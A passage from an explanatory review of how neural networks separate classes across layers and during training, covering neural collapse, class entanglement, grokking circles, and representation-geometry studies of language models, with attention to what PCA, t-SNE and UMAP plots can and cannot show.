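The law emerges gradually during training. In an untrained network, the ratio may rise from layer to layer. The early layers improve first, and the later ones catch up. In the 20-layer network, the law was visible by epoch 100, although the ratio in the last hidden layer kept changing until after epoch 400. In a small MNIST network, Hui and colleagues saw the last hidden layer collapse first and the earlier layers follow, to a lesser extent. This is compatible with the early layers improving first, because He and Su measured how much separation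 each layer adds, while Hui and colleagues measured the total accumulated up to each layer. Hui and colleagues describe their result as preliminary and based on one experiment.

The law is much less general than its name suggests:

- It was often unclear without batch normalisation, a step that rescales each unit's values to a standard mean and spread over a batch of images.
- In ResNets it applied to blocks of two or three layers instead of single layers, and it was weaker in the deeper ResNet18.
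- Convolutional networks followed it only with a careful choice of depth, filter size and number of channels.
- It was only approximate on test images.
- It did not appear in BERT, a language model.

He and Su argue that a network benefits when each layer reduces the ratio by the same factor. Suppose two layers together reduce it to a sixteenth of its initial value. If a disturbance to the weights adds a small amount ε to each layer's factor, the combined factor changes by about 0.5ε when both factors are ¼, but by 0.625ε when they are ½ and ⅛. This assumes that the disturbance affects every layer equally, which they admit is unlikely. They also compared ordinary training with a procedure that trained the first ten layers while the last ten were frozen, then the reverse. The network trained in two stages followed the law less closely (a correlation of −0.971) and had a test accuracy of 19.7%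 on CIFAR-10, compared with 23.9% for the network trained normally. This is only one pair of networks, and both had low accuracy for a ten-class task.

Adding layers doesn't necessarily increase separation, since ρ may move closer to 1. On Fashion-MNIST, the 20-layer networks ended with a higher trace ratio than the 8-layer ones. The ratio was lowest at 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10. *On the Implicit Bias Towards Minimal Depth of Deep Neural Networks* similarly reports that sufficiently deep networks converge to about the same effective depth, which is the first layer where assigning each example to the nearest class mean is accurate. It argues that separation in the intermediate layers may be a better guide to generalisation than collapse in the last one.

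No theory yet fully explains the law. A linear map leaves the trace ratio roughly unchanged, so the improvement must come from the nonlinear steps. *Spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks* proposes a model borrowed from physics in which the amounts of noise and nonlinearity determine whether all layers separate the data equally or most of the separation happens in the shallow or deep layers. In this model, He and Su's law is one case among several.

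Some pairs of classes also separate in earlier layers than others, which an average over all classes hides. In Hoyt and Owen's t-SNE plots of a clothing classifier, trousers were already separate from every other class at layer 17. Sandals separated from the other footwear by layer 69, and sneakers from ankle boots by layer 101. Upper-body clothes separated only near the end, at layer 173. These layer numbers are approximate because t-SNE can exaggerate gaps, but distinctions that are hard for the network seem to need more layers.

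### Classes that stay entangled

Other evidence suggests that hidden layers don't simply push the classes apart. Frosst, Papernot and Hinton (2019), in *Analyzing and Improving Representations with the Soft Nearest Neighbor Loss*, measured how entangled the classes are, meaning how close examples of different classes lie compared with examples of the same class. For each example i in a batch of b, they compute

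−ln ( Σ exp(−dᵢⱼ²/T) / Σ exp(−dᵢₖ²/T) )

and average over the batch. Here d is the distance between two representations. The upper sum covers the other examples of i's class, and the lower sum covers all the other examples. The temperature T sets how far the neighbourhood reaches, and they use the value that gives the lowest score. Suppose T is 1 and an example has only two neighbours, one of its own class at distance 1 and one of another class at distance 2. Its score is 0.05. If the two neighbours swap places, the score is 3.05.

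Frosst and colleagues tracked this score in the last block of a ResNet during training on CIFAR-10. It fell sharply at first in every layer, then rose again in all but the final one, where it kept falling. They suggest that the lower layers come to represent features that several classes share, such as wheels on cars and trucks, and that only the final layer has to sort the images by class.

These results may be compatible with He and Su's law. The two studies used different networks, and Frosst and colleagues looked at layers inside a block, where the law doesn't apply even in shallow ResNets. The two measures can also disagree about the same layer. If a layer represents an object's class along a few directions and its pose, colour and background along many others, the trace ratio can be low while an image's nearest neighbours show objects of other classes in the same pose. Computing both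 measures for the same checkpoints would show whether this explains the different results.

Frosst and colleagues also trained networks with an extra reward for entanglement in the hidden layers. Average test accuracy rose from 98.8% to 99.2% on MNIST and from 90.3% to 91.1% on Fashion-MNIST, over four runs each. On CIFAR-10 it rose from 89.7% to 89.9% over 100 runs. (The averages printed for SVHN repeat the CIFAR-10 figures and exceed the best SVHN runs, so they are probably a copying error.) The gains are small, and the usual methods of reducing overfitting, which these networks did not use, might have produced the same gains. Still, forcing classes to mix in the hidden layers did not reduce accuracy, though one might have expected it to. Ciceri, Cassani and colleagues (2023), in *Inversion dynamics of class manifolds in deep learning reveals tradeoffs underlying generalisation*, also argue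 that too much separation can lead to overfitting and that good generalisation involves some entanglement.

### Is more separation better?

Greater class separation usually goes with higher accuracy on the classes a network was trained on, but it can make the network less useful for other tasks. *Why Do Better Loss Functions Lead to Less Transferable Features?* (Kornblith, Chen and colleagues, 2020) compared loss functions on ImageNet. Many gave higher accuracy than the standard softmax loss, but their representations worked substantially worse as fixed inputs to classifiers for other tasks. The penultimate-layer representations with the greatest class separation were the most accurate on ImageNet but transferred worst.

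Once a class has shrunk to a point, its members can no longer be told apart. In Hoyt and Owen's clothing network, for example, the t-SNE clusters for two kinds of bag were far apart in the early layers, had joined by about layer 91, and seemed to have merged by layers 163 to 173. The training labels did not distinguish the two kinds, so training did not require the network to keep them apart. An earlier layer would be a better starting point for sorting handbags from clutches.

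Hui and colleagues quantify the loss with a thought experiment. Suppose a network learns only to tell animals from objects, using images from ten equally common classes, five in each group. If it collapses completely, it maps every image to one of two points. A classifier that uses only these points must give the same answer for every image at a point, so it can be right about only one class per point, and its accuracy on the ten classes can't exceed 20%. In general, K points can carry at most log₂ K bits of information about an image, which is 1 bit for two classes and about 10 for a thousand.

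Collapse is never complete in real networks, so they also ran an experiment. They trained a ResNet18 to tell animals from objects, using four kinds of each, and saved checkpoints. Then they trained each checkpoint further to recognise the eight kinds separately. Checkpoints that had collapsed more ended up with lower test accuracy. A similar experiment with odd and even digits gave the same result. But the more collapsed checkpoints had presumably also trained for longer, so something else about long training may have made them harder to retrain.

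Kornblith and colleagues found that the choice of loss made little difference when they retrained the whole network for the new task. This seems to conflict with the results of Hui and colleagues, who also retrained all the layers, but a network needs to keep far less detail to separate two classes than to separate ImageNet's thousand. Kornblith and colleagues also found that networks trained with different losses differed only in their last few layers. The detail that a new task needs is probably still present in the earlier layers, and retraining can restore it in the later ones.

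Collapse may even help with some new tasks. *Topological Neural Collapse* notes that earlier studies, including Galanti, György and Hutter's, linked it to a network's ability to transfer to new classes. This is plausible when the network has learned many classes and the new ones are similar to them. If a network has learned to ignore pose and background across a hundred bird species, ignoring them should also help it recognise another species, but not if the new task is to identify the pose.

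### What a flat plot shows of collapse

A two-dimensional plot can show the final arrangement exactly only for two or three classes. One orthogonal projection places the ten equally spaced class means of a collapsed CIFAR-10 network at the corners of a regular decagon. Classes at opposite corners then look 3.2 times as far apart as neighbouring ones, though the real distances are equal. A reader who sees cats next to dogs in such a plot might conclude that the network still represents them as similar, when their positions depend only on the choice of projection.

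Papyan and colleagues avoided this problem by drawing only three randomly chosen CIFAR-10 classes in three dimensions. Their pictures show 20 images per class moving onto the class means between epochs 2 and 350. Three means fit into three dimensions without distortion, so the angles between them are accurate. However, the pictures leave out any scatter in the layer's other dimensions, and Papyan and colleagues offer them only as an illustration.

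A fixed linear projection shows the classes shrinking if the axes keep the same scale. If the program rescales the axes at each epoch, the reader has to compare cluster size with the gaps between clusters. A t-SNE plot can hide the shrinking entirely. Progress from layer to layer is also hard to see. He and Su plotted the first two principal components of each layer in an 8-layer network and found no quantitative pattern in the plots, although the trace ratio fell by a nearly constant factor with each layer.

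Plots are better at showing what happens inside a class. The trace ratio would not have shown that the bags formed two groups, or that the classes in Hoyt and Owen's CIFAR-10 network were ellipsoids pointing towards the origin. A table of the 45 cosines between centred class means is more useful than a plot for checking collapse itself, because a reader can compare each cosine directly with −0.11.

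## What do these methods show in language models?

A language model is also a classifier. It reads some text, called the context, and gives a probability to every possible next token, where a token is a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. Training lowers −ln p, where p is the probability given to the token that came next. Image classifiers use the same loss. Each token is a class, and the examples of the class "cat" are all the contexts that come just before "cat" in the training text.

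The vocabulary of GPT-2, an early language model, has about 50,000 tokens, too many for each to have its own colour. Many contexts also have several acceptable continuations, so contexts from different classes often belong close together. Researchers have therefore coloured contexts by a few broad kinds of next token, or plotted a small set of concepts, such as the numbers in an arithmetic task. A dot may also stand for a token's embedding, the vector that represents the token as it enters the network, whatever the context.

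### Fifty thousand classes in 768 dimensions

In neural collapse, the class means end up equally far apart, and K equally spaced points need K − 1 dimensions. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 768 units in its penultimate layer, which is enough for 769 classes, so its 50,000 class means can't all be equally spaced.

They can come fairly close, however. Take K vectors of length one in d dimensions. The table of cosines between them has at most d nonzero eigenvalues, which add up to K, so the squares of all the cosines add up to at least K²/d. After removing the K cosines of 1 between each vector and itself, the mean squared cosine between different vectors is at least

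(K/d − 1) / (K − 1)

For 50,000 tokens and 768 dimensions, the square root of this is 0.036, so a typical pair is about 2 degrees from perpendicular. Random directions are almost as close to perpendicular on average, although the pair with the smallest angle, out of 1.25 billion, would be about 12 degrees short of a right angle.

Language breaks the other conditions for collapse more seriously. Wu and Papyan (2024) point out in *Linguistic Collapse* that some tokens are far more common than others, that most language models train for only a few epochs, and that the same context can precede different tokens. They used TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Over half of its sequences begin "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. The network gives these four words the same representation every time, so it can't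 place them at both the mean for commas and the mean for whatever else follows. The average loss at this point can't fall below 0.56 however long training lasts.

### How close small language models come to collapse

Wu and Papyan trained 230 models with between 3.4 million and 205 million weights, for up to ten epochs. The models had 29,233 classes and between 64 and 1,024 dimensions. Since full collapse was impossible, they measured how far each model moved towards it:

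- **Spread within classes** fell as models grew, especially as they grew wider, and closely tracked the loss on new text.
- **Spacing of the class means** became more even over the surface of a sphere. The angles between them did not become more equal, and some pairs of tokens stayed much closer than others.
- **Output weights** did not line up with the class means as models grew, though the degree of misalignment became more similar from token to token.
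- **Predictions** agreed more and more often with a rule that picks the token with the nearest class mean.

The measure of spread was a version of the class-distance normalised variance that divides by the squared distance between the class means a second time, to emphasise pairs that are hard to tell apart. Doubling every activation therefore cuts the score to a quarter without separating the classes any better. The class means did move further from the overall mean in wider and longer-trained models, so larger activations may explain part of the fall in the score.

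Larger models usually have both lower loss and more collapse, so a correlation across sizes can't show whether the two are related apart from size. Wu and Papyan therefore compared 21 models of the same design that differed only in the order of their training text. Even spacing and agreement with the nearest-mean rule each accounted for about 49% of the variation in loss. Spread within classes accounted for only 19% (p = 0.0485), a result that would not be significant after correcting for the seven measures they tested. All 21 models had two layers and trained for one epoch, so the comparison provides little evidence about large models.

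### Why numbers form circles

Arithmetic tasks avoid the problem of too many classes. In addition modulo 113, the network takes two numbers from 0 to 112 and predicts the remainder when their sum is divided by 113. A small transformer first memorises the sums in its training set, while its loss on other sums stays high. Many epochs later, it suddenly starts getting the other sums right. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

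The network can solve the task by placing the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock. Suppose two numbers sit at angles A and B on a circle of radius one. Adding their vectors gives a vector of length 2cos((A − B)/2) at angle (A + B)/2. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 are at 270 and 150 degrees, so their sum has length 1 and points to 210 degrees. Adding 1 to itself gives a vector of length 2 at 30 degrees. Both sums equal 2 modulo 12, and their vectors point in opposite directions along the same line. The summed vectors for all pairs with the same answer fall on one line through the centre, so the later layers only have to identify the line. They can't do this for opposite numbers, such as 3 and 9, because their vectors cancel out.

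*Clustering and Alignment* (2024) shows such circles forming in a simplified transformer with two-dimensional embeddings, though the embeddings sometimes form grids instead. It explains these shapes by proposing that training pulls together pairs of numbers that have the same answer and lines up their embeddings. To test this, it simulates particles under only these two forces, and they also form circles and grids.

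With more dimensions, researchers look for circles using PCA. *Learning to grok* (2024) describes a model that learned modular multiplication from examples in its context. PCA showed two circles, with the numbers in order of their logarithms. A number's logarithm here is the exponent that produces it. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3, starting with 3⁰, are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so the logarithm of 6 is 3. Adding logarithms multiplies the numbers, so a circle is as useful for multiplication as for addition. A deeper model had no such pattern in its embeddings but had a similar one in its later layers. A missing circle in one layer is therefore weak evidence that a network hasn't learned the rule.

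A circle in a plot of the embeddings shows that the network represents the numbers as wrapping around at 113, but not how the later layers use this. The circle appears whenever the distance between two embeddings depends only on the difference between their numbers modulo 113. The principal components are then always sines and cosines, and plotting a sine against the cosine of the same frequency gives a circle.

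### Finding the moment of generalisation

*How to visualize training dynamics in neural networks*, a 2025 blog-post tutorial published by the machine-learning conference ICLR, plots checkpoints instead of numbers. Its example is a one-layer transformer that learned addition modulo 113 over 500 epochs, with 80% of the number pairs used for training and the rest for validation. At each checkpoint, the losses on a fixed set of validation pairs form a vector, and PCA places the vectors from all the checkpoints in one plot. If a network learned half the examples and then the other half, its path across the plot would move in one direction and then turn.

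In the tutorial's plot, the path changes direction exactly when the validation loss drops. The plot adds little here, because its coordinates come from the validation losses and the ordinary loss curve shows the same drop. A bend alone is also weak evidence, since PCA bends the path of a random walk. The tutorial uses addition because the transition is already well known, so a method that missed it would clearly be inadequate. The plot should be more useful when several groups of examples improve at different times and the average loss hides those separate improvements.

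The second analysis in the ICLR Blogposts tutorial uses only the weights. It summarises each checkpoint with a few statistics, such as the mean, variance and overall size of the weights, and fits a hidden Markov model to the sequence. In this model, training is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with typical statistics and fixed probabilities of moving to the other states. The approach comes from *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics*, a 2023 paper by Hu and others.

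The fitted model divided the run into three phases, which roughly matched memorisation, generalisation and a final settling period. The model had no access to the losses, so the match is informative. However, weights that drift steadily would also produce a series of phases, and this task has an unusually sharp transition. A fair test would use several runs of a task where nobody knows the phases in advance.

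### A transformer small enough to draw

Odonnat, Bouaziz and Cabannes (2025), in *Clustering Head*, gave a transformer two-dimensional representations so that they could plot its vectors directly, without projection. In the simplest version of their task, the input is a string of 12 zeros and ones, and the answer is the sum of the first five digits modulo 2.

The network has one attention step, which takes a weighted average of the 12 digits' vectors. Ideally, it would give the irrelevant positions no weight and treat the first five positions alike. Each input would then land on one of six points, depending on how many of its first five digits are ones. The final part of the network would only have to assign each point to the right answer.

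In the training run that Odonnat and colleagues illustrate, the inputs had no clear arrangement at epoch 244, but by epoch 260 they had formed clusters and the loss had dropped. At epoch 340, the final part of the network classified only some of the clusters correctly. The loss then dropped again, and by epoch 365 it had learned the rest. Other runs produced more than six clusters, or unusual groupings that still worked on new inputs. *A Mechanistic Study of Transformers Training Dynamics*, a 2026 conference paper on the same task, also reports two stages of learning. It attributes sudden spikes in the loss to the steps that rescale vectors to a standard length.

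Class separation would be a poor measure of the first stage. In the ideal network, the six points lie on a straight line in order of the number of ones, so the two answers alternate along it. Even the best linear probe would classify only 22 of the 32 possible five-digit strings correctly. The plot shows that the network has already completed much of the task by grouping all the inputs that need the same treatment.

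### Analogies as parallel arrows

In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Transformers*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) plotted embeddings before and after a network learned to make analogies. They invented 20 entities in two groups of ten. Each entity had a counterpart in the other group, and the two had the same relations to the members of their own groups. They trained the network on most of the pairs of counterparts, then tested whether it could find the counterparts of the remaining entities.

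A one-layer transformer with 128 dimensions first memorised the training facts, then learned to combine two facts, and learned analogies last. Before training, the two groups of entities were scattered in a PCA plot. After 1,000 steps, the groups had similar shapes, and the arrows from each entity to its counterpart were roughly parallel. The network could then find a counterpart by adding the same vector to any entity in the first group.

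Minegishi and colleagues checked the pattern in the full space with two measures. The sum of the squared distances between counterparts fell before the network became good at analogies, and the cosine between f and the step from an entity to its counterpart rose as the network improved. The cosine is the better test of parallel arrows, because two groups can be perfectly aligned but far apart. The researchers acknowledge that these results are correlations, and changing the embeddings directly would be a stronger test.

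They also gave analogy puzzles to two trained language models, Gemma-2 2B and 9B, with about 2 billion and 9 billion weights. In both, counterparts moved closer together in the later layers as the probability of the correct answer rose. In PCA plots of the smaller model, the two groups were poorly aligned at layer 7 and well aligned at layer 21. These changes occur across the layers of a trained model, so they don't show how the models learned to solve the puzzles.

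### Plotting how a model responds to each token

*Embryology of a Language Model* (Wang, Baker and colleagues, 2025) follows a small model trained on ordinary text, computer code and scientific papers. The model has 3 million weights and two layers, each with eight attention heads, which copy information from earlier tokens to later ones. Each dot represents a token in its context. Its coordinates are 16 numbers called susceptibilities, one for each head, rather than activations.

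To estimate a susceptibility, Wang and colleagues make many small random changes to the weights, favouring those that keep the average loss low. Roughly speaking, they compare two quantities:

χ = −Cov(ΔL, ℓ − L)

Here ΔL is the rise in average loss caused by changes to the head's weights, ℓ is the loss on this token and L is the average loss over all tokens. If the changes to a head that raise the average loss most also make this token especially hard to predict, χ is negative, which suggests that the head helps to predict the token. A positive value suggests that the head hinders that prediction. χ also approximates how the head's contribution to errors on new text would change if the token became slightly more common in that context. Two tokens therefore lie close together if the heads respond similarly to small changes in how often they occur.

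Wang and colleagues used UMAP to plot 260,000 tokens at each of four checkpoints. They coloured the dots by eight patterns, including word beginnings, word endings, numbers and spaces. At step 900 of about 50,000, the dots formed a long, thin shape and were barely sorted by colour. By the end of training, the colours had formed bands along it. The shape is long because the 16 heads mostly vary together, and at the end of training one principal component accounted for 95% of the variance.

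Between steps 9,000 and 17,500, the body thickened as repeated phrases moved to one side. Over the same steps, the model was developing an induction circuit, a set of heads that continues a repeated phrase. If "the cat" has already appeared, the circuit makes "cat" more likely after the next "the". The thickening doesn't depend on UMAP, since the second principal component's share of the variance among these tokens rose from 2.3% to 6.4% over the same period.

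Wang and colleagues also noticed a pattern in the plots that they had not been looking for. Spaces that follow other spaces formed a fin on the side of the body, and the number of preceding spaces tended to increase towards the fin's edge. The first three principal components did not show the fin. The researchers varied UMAP's settings and ignored any pattern that did not appear under all of them. They also found that the average susceptibilities changed with the number of preceding spaces. This is good evidence that the model distinguishes spaces by how many precede them, but the researchers don't yet know how it counts them.

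Four models with different starting weights and orders of training text produced similar bodies, each with a fin. In only two of the models did a group of spaces separate from the body during training. UMAP can exaggerate gaps, so the evidence that the fin exists is stronger than the evidence that it separated. The way the model's vocabulary treats spaces may make the fin unusually prominent.

### Expansion and compression during pretraining

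For the largest models, these studies report measurements instead of plots. In *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) studied published checkpoints from two model families, Pythia (160 million to 12 billion weights) and OLMo-2 (1 billion and 7 billion). They ran about 10,000 passages of text through each checkpoint and recorded the last layer's representation of each passage's final token.

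Their main measure, RankMe, estimates how many dimensions the representations use. If pᵢ is the share of the variance along principal component i, then

RankMe = exp(−Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Four components with equal variance give a score of 4. If one component holds 97% of the variance and the others hold 1% each, the score is 1.2. A second measure is how steeply the variance falls from one component to the next.

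The loss fell fairly smoothly during training, but RankMe dropped during a short initial phase, rose to two or three times its previous level, then fell again. In the 7-billion-weight OLMo-2 model, RankMe showed signs of another rise later. All the layers followed the same broad sequence.

Li and colleagues compared these phases with what the Pythia models had learned. They looked up the longest part of each context that occurred in the training text and counted which tokens followed it. Most of these matches were no more than four tokens long. During the expansion, the models' probabilities agreed more and more with these counts, which suggests that the models were learning short phrases. The agreement peaked near the end of the phase. Accuracy on factual questions rose mostly during the compression that followed, though accuracy on a multiple-choice science test rose in both phases. The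 timing doesn't show that compression caused the improvement, and they describe their findings as mainly correlational.

The same three phases appeared in a simple linear model with a softmax output. The common classes separated first, then the representations expanded, and finally they compressed as the rare classes separated. The compression disappeared when all classes were equally common, or when there were enough dimensions for every class. These are two of the conditions neural collapse requires, so the same features of language that prevent full collapse may also produce the compression.

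In another experiment, Li and colleagues removed some principal components from the representations and tested the models on the science questions again. This experiment matters for anyone who plots the first two components.

| Components kept | Pythia, 1 billion weights | Pythia, 6.9 billion | OLMo-2, 7 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 83.8% | 89.6% | 97.0% |
| All except the top 10 | 84.9% | 89.3% | 96.6% |
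| Only the top 50 | 31.8% | 32.7% | 30.8% |
| Only the top 10 | 22.5% | 20.2% | 15.5% |

The ten directions with the most variance were neither necessary nor sufficient for answering these questions. A PCA plot would show two of those ten. RankMe uses every direction, but one with very high variance can still dominate the score. If 1,000 directions have equal variance, the score is 1,000. Adding one direction with as much variance as all the others combined reduces it to 63, although the original directions haven't changed. RankMe may therefore fall because a few directions that a task doesn't need have grown.

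After pretraining, the RankMe of an 8-billion-weight model rose while the model learned from example answers and from pairs of better and worse answers. It fell during reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program judged correct. On a set of mathematics problems, the model solved more after reinforcement learning than before when it had 16 attempts per problem, but fewer when it had 256. Li and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning made its answers less varied.

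### What limits plots of larger models

A few unusually long vectors can dominate a PCA plot of a language model. In *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction*, Ning, Rangaraju and Kuo (2025) examined GPT-2 Large (774 million weights) and LLaMa-7B (about 7 billion). In the middle layers of both, the vector for the first token in a text is far longer than the rest, almost regardless of what the token is. In a 1,024-token passage, a first vector 100 times as long as each of the others would account for 91% of the total squared length, and PCA would mostly show the difference between the first token and everything else.

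Ning and colleagues therefore left out the first token or scaled every vector to length one. Scaling also prevented the later layers, which have longer vectors, from hiding the earlier ones. The adjusted plots showed that attention steps and the small networks that follow them write to different regions of the space. But scaling discards any information in a vector's length, so plotting the data both with and without it is worthwhile. Even after these precautions, some UMAP plots of LLaMa contained a few distant dots that squeezed all the others into a small area.

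The amount of data is another obstacle. Ning and colleagues recorded vectors at six points in each of LLaMa's 32 blocks, for 64 passages of 2,048 tokens. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the total is about 103 billion numbers for one finished model, and 100 checkpoints would need 100 times as many. OLMo-2 trained on about 4 trillion tokens, so any plot can show only a tiny sample of its training text. Researchers also depend on developers to publish checkpoints from the middle of training, which few do for their largest models.

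| Study | What the researchers examined | Largest model, in weights | Through training? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | A dot for each token in context | 3 million | Yes |
| Wu and Papyan | Measures of collapse | 205 million | Compared models trained for different lengths of time |
| Ning and colleagues | Dots for tokens, layers and positions | 7 billion | No |
| Minegishi and colleagues | Distances between invented entities | 9 billion | Only in small models |
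| Li and colleagues | Two numbers for each checkpoint | 12 billion | Yes |

The largest model followed through pretraining in these studies has 12 billion weights, but the largest whose individual contexts were plotted during training has only 3 million. Li and colleagues say they stopped at 12 billion because their computing power was limited.

A plot that answers a narrow question can need much less storage. For example, a researcher could choose 10,000 contexts in which the next token is "is", "are" or "was", and save only those three logits at each checkpoint. A softmax over the three gives each token's probability, assuming one of them comes next, so each context can be plotted as a point in the softmax triangle. For 100 checkpoints, the researcher would store only 3 million numbers, whatever the size of the model. The plot would show when the model learned to tell the three verbs apart,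 but the researcher would need a separate curve to show how much probability it gave to the rest of the vocabulary.
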